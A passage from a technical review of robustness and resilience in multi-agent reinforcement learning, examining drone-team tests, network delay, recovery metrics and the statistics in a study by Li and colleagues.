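These results have limits for real teams because the policies in both papers depend on the full current state, which a drone cannot see. Zhang and colleagues' algorithms also handle only uncertain rewards and treat the transition model as known. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a different uncertainty set, in which the nominal model applies with probability $1-R$ and anything can happen with probability $R$. Li and colleagues use a similar mixture, but for action disturbances rather than the physics.

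### Fifty changed simulators

For their worst-of-50 test of changed environments, Li and colleagues draw the simulator settings uniformly from given ranges. The settings probably stay fixed within a rollout, which would avoid cases such as a drone changing weight in mid-air.

The appendix lists the settings and their ranges. Going by the names and descriptions in that list, many of them do not change the dynamics:

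| Environment | Changes the physical system | Changes the starting state | Changes the scoring or the length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotors | Number and size of obstacles | – | Collision rewards and penalties, distance that counts as a collision, episode length |
| Voltage control | Solar output, electricity demand, errors in the control actions | – | Upper and lower voltage limits, weight on reactive power |
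| Robot hands | Scale of movements and of changes in orientation | Noise in position, rotation, joint angles and joint speeds | Weight on rotation |
| Traffic | Speed, acceleration and braking limits, spacing between cars | Initial traffic density | None clearly |

The quadrotor settings are the least convincing. The reward for a collision ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. If these are the actual values, half the draws reward the team for crashing. They may instead be changes to a default value, since the range for obstacle density also includes negative numbers.

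Episodes last from 10 to 20 seconds, so a team that loses one point per second would score −10 in the shortest episode and −20 in the longest, even if it flew equally well in both.

The list also includes the probability of sampling from the replay buffer, which stores past experience for training. Li and colleagues describe this probability as affecting learning, so it should not affect a frozen policy unless the simulator also uses it to choose starting states.

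For the robot hands, six of the nine settings add noise to the starting state. A team that does well in these six can handle unusual starting positions, which is closer to the study's definition of resilience than to robustness against changed physics.

The voltage settings have a more serious problem. The upper voltage limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 and the lower limit from 0.65 to 1.25. If the software draws them independently, the lower limit will be above the upper one in about 41 per cent of draws, or roughly 20 of the 50 rollouts, and no voltage can satisfy both. Because the test reports only the worst return, the voltage score could easily come from one of these rollouts.

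Smaller inconsistencies make the test hard to reproduce. The electricity demand setting appears twice with different ranges, and the list has no setting for mass, which the text gives as an example of a changed parameter.

Fifty draws also rarely include harmful combinations of settings. With nine independent settings, the chance that at least one draw has all nine in the more harmful half of their ranges is only about 9 per cent.

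A cleaner test would keep the original scoring and episode length, vary only the physical settings, and test every policy on the same 50 draws. It would also report the settings that produced the worst result, so an engineer could tell whether extra obstacles or weaker motors caused the failure.

### Acting on out-of-date information

Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, measure how stale an agent's information is by its age:

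$$\Delta(t) = t - T(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current time and $T(t)$ is the time at which the source generated the newest information the agent holds. The age rises until a fresher message arrives, so delay and loss both increase it.

For example, suppose drone 2 flies at 3 metres per second and sends its position to drone 1 ten times a second. Each message takes 80 milliseconds to arrive.

| Moment | Age of the position | Distance drone 2 has since travelled |
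|---|---|---|
| A message arrives | 80 ms | 0.24 m |
| Just before the next one arrives | 180 ms | 0.54 m |
| The same, after one lost message | 280 ms | 0.84 m |
| The same, after two lost messages | 380 ms | 1.14 m |

If the network loses 10 per cent of messages independently, two losses in a row will occur about once every ten seconds.

Unlike random sensor noise, this error always places a moving partner behind its true position, so averaging the last few messages increases the error.

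A policy can learn to correct for a fixed delay because its partner has always moved for the same number of steps since sending a message. Variable delay is harder to correct for, because the partner could have moved 0.2 metres or a full metre since sending the same message. Timestamps help because the receiver can use them to work out how old each message is.

The team can also cause its own delays. Agarwal and colleagues' agents request measurements from a cloud server over a shared network. If they send requests too rarely, their information gets old, but if they send them too often, messages queue up and the information again arrives late. The experiments included 5 to 50 agents sharing Wi-Fi, as well as mobile networks with round trips of 0.07 to 0.83 seconds. Drone 2 would travel 2.5 metres during the longest round trip. A simulator that draws delays from a fixed distribution misses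 this effect because its delays do not grow when the agents send more messages.

### Training on an unreliable network

*CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) measured how much a poor network harms performance in a distributed task with a single agent. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole and earns one point per step, up to 500. A small computer ran the simulated cart and a desktop computer ran the policy, so observations and actions had to cross a real network.

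In the "degraded" condition, Purves and Liò added further delay, jitter (random variation in the delay) and loss to real Wi-Fi. The average delay was 80 milliseconds, with 40 milliseconds of jitter and 10 per cent loss. The table gives average scores over ten training runs:

| Training | Simulator without delay | Normal Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network effects | 495 | 173 | 92 |
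| Fixed delay of 50 ms | 482 | 348 | 218 |
| Delay, jitter and loss | 476 | 442 | 378 |

Training with all three network effects lowered the score by 19 points in the undisturbed simulator and raised it by 286 points on degraded Wi-Fi. In a second task, where an agent finds a key and unlocks a door, the same training raised the success rate on degraded Wi-Fi from 44 to 74 per cent.

Purves and Liò then trained separate CartPole policies, each with one network effect. On degraded Wi-Fi, the policies scored 275 after training with a fixed delay, 308 with loss and 315 with random delay. They conclude that jitter and loss do more harm than constant delay.

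The evidence for that ranking is weak. The fixed-delay policies scored 275 in this comparison but 218 in the main one, although the paper describes both as trained with a constant 50 milliseconds and tested on degraded Wi-Fi. It doesn't explain the 57-point difference, which is larger than random delay's 40-point lead over fixed delay. The training conditions also differed in strength, since the random delay averaged only about 16 milliseconds, but the policies trained with it did well despite seeing much less delay. Variation probably does matter, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

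It is also uncertain how far the scores apply to teams, as Purves and Liò acknowledge. In CartPole, the policy receives late information about the pole it is balancing. A drone usually balances with its own sensors, and only the information about its neighbours arrives late. The drone may therefore stay in the air on a network too slow to keep the pole balanced, but still collide with another drone.

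### Correcting late messages

*Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) deals with late messages in teams without changing the trained policies. A filter between the incoming messages and the policy replaces each late message with an estimate of the sender's current state.

Suppose drone 1 last estimated that drone 2 was 4.0 metres along a line, and drone 2 moves about 0.3 metres per step. A message now arrives that is two steps old and gives a position of 4.5 metres. The filter handles it in three steps:

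1. It predicts where drone 2 was when it sent the message. A recurrent network, trained on recordings of the team without delays, estimates the change since the last estimate. If that estimate was for one step earlier, the prediction is 4.3 metres.
2. It corrects the prediction with the message, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain estimates.
3. It rolls the corrected estimate forward by two steps to the present.

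For a single position, the correction is

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + K(z - \bar{x}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the prediction, $z$ is the position in the message, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of their errors. If the two variances are equal, $K$ is 0.5 and the corrected position is 4.4 metres. Rolling it forward gives 5.0 metres, and the policy receives this figure instead of 4.5.

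The filter saves the corrected estimate of 4.4 metres and starts from there when the next message arrives, so errors from rolling forward do not build up from one message to the next. If messages stop, the filter keeps predicting from the last saved estimate.

Mednikov and Gal tested the filter in six simulated tasks with artificial delays. The gain was largest in Walker2d, where several agents control the joints of one walking robot. Performance collapsed at even the smallest delays without the filter, but the robot kept walking over a much wider range of delays with it. A simpler Kalman filter, which assumed basic motion instead of using a learned model, failed on this task. In Buzz Wire, where agents move a shared object with simple dynamics, the two filters did about equally well.

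In two particle-world tasks, the results were comparable to those of Rainbow Delay Compensation, a method that builds delay into the team's training. This makes the filter useful for an operator who cannot retrain a team. In the more realistic simulators, however, Mednikov and Gal had to smooth the agents' actions before the network could learn the dynamics, so a team with jerky control might need retraining before it can use the filter.

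Without observation noise, the recurrent network alone did about as well as the full filter, which adds a correction step. With 10 or 20 per cent noise, the full filter did clearly better in Walker2d but had no real advantage in Buzz Wire.

The tests assume that each agent observes its own state perfectly and that messages carry timestamps and arrive in order. The largest gain comes from agents that share one body, where a real robot could use wires instead of radio. The particle-world tasks may be a better guide for separate drones, but the network's predictions were less accurate in those tasks because the agents' choices were harder to predict.

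The network also learns how teammates move when nothing is wrong. If drone 2 has a failing motor and its messages stop, the filter will keep predicting normal flight, and drone 1 may steer around a position that drone 2 never reached.

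## Recovery after a disruption or the loss of an agent

Suppose two drones earn 10 points per second while they hover at their goals, until a gust scatters them. Plotted against time, their score per second falls from 10 to a lowest point, then climbs back. Three moments describe this curve: when the disruption begins, when the score is lowest and when recovery ends. Li and colleagues measure resilience by the return, which doesn't record any of these moments.

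### Scoring the whole curve

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure of resilience on these three moments. The paper's concept of resilience covers preparing for a disruption, withstanding it, recovering from it and reorganising in response.

The method compares a performance curve $P(t)$, recorded with the disruption, with a reference curve $R(t)$, recorded without it. If the disruption begins at $t_d$, performance is lowest at $t_f$ and recovery ends at $t_r$, the failure profile $F$ and the recovery profile $G$ are

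$$F = \frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}$$

A profile of 1 means that the team did as well in that phase as it would have done without the disruption. The score weights each profile by the length of its phase:

$$J = \frac{t_d + F\,(t_f - t_d) + G\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}$$

In this invented example, the gust hits two teams 10 seconds into the flight, and both reach their lowest point 2 seconds later. All changes are linear. The quick team falls further but recovers sooner.

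| | Quick team | Slow team |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score per second | 2 | 6 |
| Recovery ends at | 15 s | 20 s |
| Points earned in the first 20 s | 180 | 180 |
| $F$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| $G$, measured to 20 s | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| $J$, measured to 20 s for both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $J$, measured to each team's own recovery | 0.87 | 0.90 |

If both curves end at the same time, the teams tie, although one took twice as long to recover. This always happens when the reference curve is flat and the totals are equal, because $J$ then depends only on the total. But if each curve ends when its team recovers, the slower team scores higher because the same 20-point loss is spread over a longer period.

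The score also depends on when the gust arrives, because the time beforehand counts as perfect performance. If the same gust struck at 100 seconds, both teams would score 0.98 over the first 110 seconds. The drop in performance and the time to recover are therefore worth reporting separately.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, use the same three moments but print the profiles differently. For each indicator $I_k$ of the group's welfare,

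$$\mathrm{FP}_k = \int_{t_d}^{t_f} \frac{I_k^{\text{disrupted}}(t)}{I_k^{\text{baseline}}(t)}\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{RP}_k = \int_{t_f}^{t_r} \frac{I_k^{\text{disrupted}}(t)}{I_k^{\text{baseline}}(t)}\,dt$$

$$\rho_k = \frac{t_d + \mathrm{FP}_k\,(t_f - t_d) + \mathrm{RP}_k\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}$$

These profiles grow with the length of each phase. If they were measured to 20 seconds, the quick team would score 3.34 and the slow team 3.22, while a team the gust never hit would score 3.9 instead of 1. The paper's average scores are below 1 in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, where the printed formula would give an undisturbed team a score of several hundred, so the software probably divides each integral by the length of its phase. With that correction and a flat baseline, the formula gives the same results as the 2024 version.

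The last step combines the $K$ indicators with a harmonic mean:

$$\rho = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\rho_k}\right)^{-1}$$

This penalises uneven results. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6.

### A high score for doing little

The 2026 paper used this measure to design rewards. Two agents harvested apples from a shared tree, where apples grew back faster if the agents left more on it. Each agent would ordinarily earn a reward only for its own apples, so this was a social dilemma rather than a fully cooperative task.

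Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ranked 500 recordings of random behaviour by their resilience scores. They then fitted a reward function that gave higher values to the higher-ranked recordings, and trained agents on a mixture of this reward and the ordinary one. They tested the agents by removing apples, slowing their regrowth and making one agent move at random for 150 steps.

Agents trained with the new rewards ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained in other ways. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of agents trained with ordinary rewards and PPO, the single-agent method behind MAPPO, but not significantly different from those of agents trained with QMIX. In a larger version with four agents, episodes lasted 1,923 steps on average with the new rewards and 1,450 with ordinary rewards. The resilience scores, 0.889 and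 0.814 respectively, did not differ significantly. The evidence that the new rewards kept the apples from running out is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised the resilience score.

The researchers rejected some of the other reward functions because they produced high resilience scores through agents harvesting very little. Any measure that compares a team with its own undisturbed performance has this weakness, because the performance of a team that already does poorly cannot fall much further.

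*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using a common baseline to compare groups of people with groups of GPT-4 language model agents in a similar harvesting game. The human groups were more resilient. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents considerably but the people only slightly. The GPT-4 agents plan in words and carry written memories from one game to the next, so the result is weak evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

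### Two quadrotor teams

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between robustness and resilience with two case studies from their quadrotor tasks, but their appendix swaps the labels. The heading and figure caption for the first case label the team robust but not resilient, while the text describes it as resilient but not robust. The second case has the opposite error. The descriptions below follow the text.

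In the first case, two drones fly to separate goals while a greedy disturbance adds small errors to both drones' observations. The drones reach roughly the right areas but cannot hold their positions because the continuing errors gradually push them away. When they restart from where the disturbance left them, with the disturbance off, both reach their goals about as well as in a normal episode.

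In the second case, two drones share one goal in a space with obstacles, and the disturbance makes the obstacles larger and more numerous. The drones still reach the goal, with minor collisions. They do worse in the resilience test, which has no added obstacles but starts both drones close to the goal. One accelerates too quickly, overshoots and has to turn back, and then neither drone can settle. Li and colleagues saw this repeatedly over several runs.

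The drones probably started close to the goal because they had handled the obstacles well enough to end the disturbed flight there. The second case therefore shows a weakness in control, but the drones were not recovering from damage. A gust that pushed them a metre off their goal might expose the same weakness.

### Similar histories, different responses

Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to state aliasing, in which two situations produce similar observation histories but need different responses. Suppose a drone's only sensor shows that it is 2 metres from its goal. The drone should brake if it is near the end of a normal flight and moving at 3 metres per second, but accelerate gently if it has just restarted and is standing still. A policy that receives only the current distance must respond the same way in both cases.

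A policy with memory can distinguish the two cases. If the previous readings were 2.6 and 2.3 metres, the drone is moving towards its goal, and if they were both 2 metres, it is not. But a policy that restarts with an empty memory has no earlier readings to compare at first.

This simple form of aliasing shouldn't occur in the simulator of Batra and colleagues, where each drone observes its own velocity. Li and colleagues mean subtler differences, but they report no test that distinguishes aliasing from the more ordinary possibility that the policy had rarely started near a goal during training. They report evidence of aliasing in both case studies in the main text, but describe it only in the second in the appendix.

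Adding training episodes that start near the goal would help distinguish these explanations. If the policy only lacked practice, it should learn to settle. If the two situations look identical to it, more practice can only teach it a compromise between braking and accelerating, and it will need memory or another sensor to tell them apart.

### When the missing agent does not return

Both quadrotor tests measure recovery only after the disturbance has been switched off. A crashed drone does not return, so recovery from a crash has to mean that the remaining drones take over its work.

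After a team loses an agent, its performance should also be compared with that of a healthy team of the reduced size. Suppose five drones can survey a field in 40 seconds and four can do it in 50. If the team of five loses one drone at the start and finishes in 52 seconds, it is 30 per cent slower than an intact team but only 4 per cent slower than a healthy team of four. The second figure better measures how well the survivors reorganised.

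One earlier approach was to crash agents deliberately during training. In *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022), each agent crashes with a probability controlled by a "coach", which is part of the training program. A crashed agent can no longer act rationally. The coach can keep the crash rate fixed, raise it steadily from zero or adjust it to the team's current performance.

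Later work suggests that deliberate crashes may be unnecessary if the team has trained at different sizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) trained drones to collect data from ground sensors. Each mission had 1 to 8 drones, 1 to 36 sensors and a 500-second limit. A drone collected a sensor's data by flying within 20 metres of it.

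An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so a program has to fill a missing drone's place with some number, which the network may process as a real position. Lamenza and colleagues' version of MADDPG, called F-MADDPG, marks which entries are valid and ignores the rest, so the same network can handle any of the team sizes.

Larger teams also produce more training data, because each drone adds one experience per step. To offset this, the method chooses a team of size $N$ with probability proportional to $1/N$. In tests without failures, the success rate of single drones was 9.7 percentage points higher after this training than when every team size was equally likely during training.

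The main comparison was between two F-MADDPG policies, one trained with varying team sizes and the other always with five drones. Neither had experienced a failure during training. Both started missions with five drones, and at every step each drone had some probability of failing permanently. As this probability rose, the fixed-size policy's success rate fell sharply, while the other's stayed high.

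Runs at the highest probabilities mainly test whether one drone can do the job alone. At a probability of 1, four of the five drones disappear after the first step, and the simulator always keeps the last one active. Under the $1/N$ rule, about 37 per cent of the training missions for the policy trained with varying team sizes would have had a single drone, whereas the fixed-size policy had never trained without partners.

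Adding failures to training brought no consistent benefit. The table gives success rates for three policies trained with varying team sizes. The probabilities are per drone per step.

| Failure probability in training | Success with no failures | Success at 0.0005 | Success at 0.002 | Mean time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% | 31.2 s |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% | 36.2 s |
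| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% | 32.9 s |

Few drones may have failed in these tests. If a step lasts one second, a drone has only a 6 per cent chance of failing during a 31-second mission, even at the higher failure probability. About three quarters of five-drone missions would then have had no failures. Each row also comes from a single training run, so the slower missions in the second row could be due to chance.

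The simulated failures were also unusually easy to detect. The drones shared their positions and the status of every sensor over a reliable link, and a failed drone immediately vanished from the other drones' observations. In a real swarm, the remaining drones might detect only that messages had stopped. A drone that broke down but stayed in the air could also obstruct the others, which is closer to the case of the crashed agents of 2022.

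A permanent loss also affects how credit is assigned during training. A drone might make a risky flight that saves its partners a long detour, then fail. In F-MADDPG, the failed drone's estimate of future reward stops at its last action, while the survivors' estimates continue with the smaller team, so the lost drone gets no credit for what its partners earn later. Lamenza and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, MA-POCA, that assigns such credit, but they found no sign that omitting it mattered in their task.

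### What helps a team recover?

Varying the team size works by exposing agents to conditions they may meet later. Li and colleagues similarly argue that agents that explore more actions visit more states, so they should recover better from unusual ones. More exploration improved resilience for MAPPO and HAPPO, but the researchers don't report how many different states the teams visited, so the improvement could have another cause.

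Communication may help too. Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, define a group as $C_K$-resilient if it keeps at least a fraction $C_K$ of its original performance after any change up to size $K$:

$$\delta(M, M') \le K \;\Rightarrow\; U(M') \ge C_K\, U(M)$$

Here $M$ is the original environment, $M'$ is the changed one, $\delta$ measures the distance between them and $U$ is the group's total reward. In the experiments, the researchers averaged performance over randomly changed environments instead of requiring the condition to hold in every one.

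The researchers tested agents on three tasks. In one, taxis carried passengers through a city where new walls could block the roads. The other two were apple-harvesting games, and in one of them the agents also had to clean a river so that apples could grow. Once the agents performed reasonably well, the researchers changed the environment and let them continue learning.

The study compared silent groups with groups that used one of four communication methods. In the method that is simplest to interpret, agents broadcast the experiences whose rewards differed most from what they had predicted, and the other agents learned from them. For example, a taxi that ran into a new wall would share that experience with the others. In another method, "global-centric" communication, agents learned to send symbols that reduced these prediction errors across the group. The table compares global-centric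 groups with silent ones after the largest changes, averaged over eight repetitions.

| Task | Communication | Reward before the change | Share kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| River cleaning | None | 3.56 | 0.06 |
| | Global-centric | 11.41 | 0.27 |
| Apple harvesting | None | 128.18 | 0.25 |
| | Global-centric | 186.50 | 0.36 |
| Taxis | None | 141.35 | 0.27 |
| | Global-centric | 197.75 | 0.34 |

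Keren and colleagues conclude that all four methods made groups more resilient. The advantage is clearest in river cleaning. For the smallest changes to the taxi task, one method kept the same share as agents that did not communicate, 0.67, and the other three kept 0.69 to 0.74, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14.

Whether communication made the taxis more resilient also depends on the measure. The average score fell by about 131 points for the communicating taxis and about 103 for the silent ones, but the communicating taxis kept a larger share of their original score and still earned more after the change. An operator interested in total income would prefer them.

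These groups were also adapting to a lasting change through further training, which is different from a fixed policy returning to normal after a fault. Broadcasting experiences gives every agent more data, which may explain part of that method's benefit. Training non-broadcasting agents for longer, until they had learned from as many experiences, would show how large that part is.

Differences between agents are a third possible source of resilience. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini (2023) cites evidence from evolutionary science that diversity makes natural systems resilient, and notes that multi-agent training commonly forces agents to behave alike so that they learn from less data. The paper introduces a measure of how differently the agents in a team behave, which researchers can use to track diversity during training or hold it at a chosen level.

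*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) tested the link between behavioral diversity and resilience with two agents of different sizes, held together by a rigid connection or joint, that had to pass through two gaps. At first, each agent could fit through either gap. After 100 rounds of training, one gap was narrowed so that only the smaller agent could fit.

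Some pairs of agents had to share the same behaviour, while others were free to differ. When the gap narrowed, the success rate of both kinds fell to about 50 per cent. Over the next 600 rounds, the agents that were free to differ became more different from each other and learned to send the larger agent through the larger gap, which the agents with shared behaviour never learned to do.

Before the gap narrowed, the unconstrained agents had learned to behave almost identically because the task gave them no reason to differ. When it narrowed, they failed just as often as the others. Their freedom to become different helped them afterwards, but only because training continued. Frozen policies, like those in the Li study, could not have adapted this way.

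The task is also designed to favour diversity, because solving it requires the two agents to do different things. When an agent is lost, interchangeable agents can be more useful. Lamenza and colleagues' drones all use the same network, so any surviving drone can collect the data that a lost one would have collected. A team of specialists could adapt well to a narrowed gap and still fail if it lost the only agent that had learned a particular job.

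## Does robustness carry over between disturbance types and agent scopes?

An engineer who has shown that a drone team copes with noisy sensors would want to know whether it also copes with faulty motors. One way to find out is to test many teams under each fault separately and see whether the same teams do well in both tests. Another is to train a team against sensor noise and see whether this also helps it cope with faulty motors.

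These two methods can give different answers. Skilled drone teams might beat unskilled ones under both sensor noise and motor failure, even though training against sensor noise only teaches drones to rely less on their sensors, which doesn't help when a motor fails. Li and colleagues used the first method, comparing teams that had not been trained against disturbances. Their statistics show whether the same teams do well under different faults, but not what such training would achieve.

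### How to compare two disturbances

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, $r$. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls as the other rises. For teams with scores $x_i$ under one disturbance and $y_i$ under another,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

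where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The table shows the calculation for four invented teams, with averages of 75 for noisy sensors and 60 for faulty motors.

| Team | Noisy sensors | Faulty motors | Distance from each average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | +15, +15 | 225 |
| B | 80 | 45 | +5, −15 | −75 |
| C | 70 | 55 | −5, −5 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 65 | −15, +5 | −75 |

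The products sum to 100 and the squared distances sum to 500 for each fault, so $r$ is 100/500, or 0.2. How well a team copes with noisy sensors is therefore a weak predictor of how well it copes with faulty motors.

Adding a fifth team that learned nothing and scores 0 under both faults raises the correlation to 0.90, although the four competent teams' scores haven't changed. The teams in the Li study were trained with deliberately varied settings, including learning rates ten times higher and lower than the default. If some of them learned very little, a high correlation may mostly reflect the gap between those teams and the rest. An engineer choosing between competent teams needs the correlation among those teams alone.

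A high correlation also doesn't guarantee good performance. If the four teams scored 9, 8, 7 and 6 with faulty motors, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but every team would be failing. An engineer can use correlations to help choose a team, but needs the scores themselves to decide whether to deploy it.

How Li and colleagues combine tasks may raise the correlations further. Their z-scores use one average and one standard deviation per task, covering all the disturbances. If two disturbances are both mild in some tasks and both severe in others, teams' scores for both will be high in the mild tasks and low in the severe ones. Pooling these tasks produces a positive correlation even if, within each task, the teams that handle one disturbance well are no better at handling the other. Standardising each disturbance separately within each task would avoid this.

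### Do the best undisturbed teams stay best?

Before comparing disturbances, Li and colleagues checked whether teams with high returns without disturbances also did well during and after one. They did when the disturbances were mild, but the link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

The figures for this trend are easy to misread. Li and colleagues report $r = 0.85$ for robustness and $r = 0.76$ for resilience, both with $p < 0.001$, meaning that unrelated quantities would produce a correlation this strong less than once in a thousand tries. But these are not correlations between undisturbed and disturbed returns. They relate the strength of that correlation to the percentage of performance that the disturbance cost. An invented example shows the difference:

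| Disturbance | Performance lost | Correlation between undisturbed and disturbed returns |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 5% | 0.95 |
| Greedy sensor noise | 30% | 0.70 |
| Learned sensor noise | 60% | 0.40 |

The last two columns lie on a falling straight line, so their correlation is −1. It would still be −1 if the values in the final column were 0.35, 0.10 and −0.20, even though undisturbed returns would then be nearly useless for predicting disturbed ones. The published 0.85 therefore shows that the link weakens steadily with damage, but not how strong the link is at any level of damage. It is positive probably because the analysis records damage as a negative change in performance.

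If a linear fit is reasonable, damage severity accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in the link for robustness ($0.85^2$) and 58 per cent for resilience.

Some of this trend follows from arithmetic. A team's disturbed return is its undisturbed return minus what it loses, so a disturbance that costs almost nothing must leave the teams in almost the same order. Suppose undisturbed returns have a standard deviation of 10 points across teams, and the losses vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$. The correlation is then

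$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+s^2}}$$

which is 0.98 when $s$ is 2, 0.71 when it is 10 and 0.32 when it is 30. What weakens the link is that some teams lose more than others. If every team lost exactly half its return, the damage would be large but the correlation would still be 1. The trend in the Li study therefore suggests that severe disturbances hit teams unevenly, which is useful to know because it means they can change which team is best.

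The link can also weaken simply because a disturbance is very severe. Such a disturbance may reduce every team to roughly the score of an untrained one. The small differences that remain are then mostly chance, so they will correlate poorly with any other measure.

Li and colleagues recommend optimising undisturbed performance when disturbances are small and using dedicated strategies when they are large, but they give no threshold between the two. Since the study measures severity by the performance lost, an engineer would have to test teams under a disturbance to learn whether it is small. Testing a few teams first could still save work, because if they all lose only a few per cent, the engineer can reasonably choose among the remaining teams by their undisturbed returns.

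The study finds a similar pattern between robustness and resilience. The two seem correlated overall, but the correlation is small under large disturbances, so Li and colleagues conclude that robustness and resilience behave independently. A small correlation doesn't establish independence, and here too it could arise because every team did about equally badly during the disturbance. The result still supports measuring both.

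### Two uncertain exceptions

Li and colleagues also found the trend with severity when they looked separately at random, greedy and learned disturbances, at observation disturbances, and at each agent scope, with $r$ at least 0.6 in each case. Action disturbances and changed environments were the exceptions. The appendix makes clear that these figures again relate the correlation between cooperation and robustness to the damage, although the main text describes them as if they were that correlation itself.

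The trend for robustness to action disturbances was weak ($r$ = 0.37), but excluding the MADDPG outliers raised $r$ to 0.69. For resilience, $r$ was 0.91 without those outliers.

A non-significant result is not evidence that the trend is absent. With $r = 0.37$ and $p = 0.19$, there must be about 14 data points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.75. The data are therefore compatible with no trend and with one as strong as the trend that appears without the outliers. It is also unclear why there are only about 14 points, since six action disturbances and three algorithms should give 18 if each point represents one disturbance and one algorithm.

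For changed environments, Li and colleagues report $r = 0.99$ for robustness and 0.85 for resilience, but neither is significant. A correlation of 0.99 can miss the usual 5 per cent threshold only if it comes from three points. With three points its $p$-value is 0.09, and with four it would be 0.01. The study has one environment disturbance and three algorithms, so there is probably one point per algorithm. Three unrelated points would give a correlation of 0.85 or stronger, positive or negative, about 35 per cent of the time, so these figures are almost no evidence of a trend.

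There is better evidence for a direct link. Under changed environments, undisturbed performance correlated with robustness at more than 0.88 and with resilience at more than 0.95, both with $p < 0.001$. The resilience correlation is unsurprising because the team is back in its normal environment and only its starting state differs, so the test nearly repeats the measurement of undisturbed performance.

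### Comparing types and scopes

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of the 13 disturbances, once for robustness and once for resilience. They report lower correlations between disturbances of different types (observation, action and environment) than between disturbances of the same type. They also report a difference between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents, and they describe the groups in both comparisons as "uncorrelated".

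The statistical support comes from analysis of variance, a test of whether several groups have different averages. For $N$ values in $k$ groups, it calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between groups}/(k-1)}{\text{variation within groups}/(N-k)}$$

A larger $F$ is harder to explain by chance, and the numbers in parentheses after $F$ are the degrees of freedom, $k-1$ and $N-k$. The comparison of disturbance types gave $F(2,153) = 9.53$ for robustness and 14.51 for resilience (both $p < 0.001$). The comparison of agent scopes gave $F(1,142) = 4.36$ for robustness and 7.00 for resilience (both $p < 0.05$).

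These tests show whether some groups of correlations are higher than others, not whether any correlation is zero. If correlations were around 0.9 between disturbances of the same type and around 0.7 between disturbances of different types, the difference could easily be significant. It would still be wrong to call the types uncorrelated, because a team that did well under one would usually do well under the other.

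With three groups, a significant result also shows only that at least one average differs from the others, not that all three types differ from one another.

### Were the correlations counted twice?

The degrees of freedom show that the test for types used 156 values and the test for scopes used 144. Thirteen disturbances form only 78 different pairs, but counting each pair in both directions gives 13 × 12 = 156. For example, sensor noise with wrong actions and wrong actions with sensor noise count as two entries, though both contain the same correlation.

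The scope test presumably leaves out the environment disturbance, which always affects the whole team. That leaves 12 disturbances, which form 66 different pairs. The figure 144 is 12 × 12, which would count every pair twice and include each disturbance's correlation with itself, which is always 1.

This explanation is an inference from the totals, because Li and colleagues do not describe how they assembled the values. If it is correct, the tests treated copies as new evidence. Duplicating every value leaves the relative size of the differences unchanged but roughly doubles $N-k$, and with it $F$. A rough correction is therefore to multiply each $F$ by the ratio of the correct degrees of freedom to the reported ones:

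$$F_{\text{types}} \times \frac{78-3}{156-3}, \qquad F_{\text{scopes}} \times \frac{66-2}{144-2}$$

| Comparison | Reported $F$ | Rescaled $F$ | Needed for $p < 0.05$ | Variation explained by the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types, robustness | 9.53 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 11% |
| Types, resilience | 14.51 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 16% |
| Scopes, robustness | 4.36 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3% |
| Scopes, resilience | 7.00 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5% |

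The differences between types remain significant, with $p$ about 0.012 for robustness and 0.0015 for resilience. The differences between scopes do not.

The final column is calculated from the reported $F$ values, and counting every value twice would not alone change it. Even if the reported results are taken at face value, the type of disturbance explains at most 16 per cent of the variation among the correlations, and the scope at most 5 per cent. Most of the variation lies within the groups, so two pairs in the same group can differ more than the group averages do.

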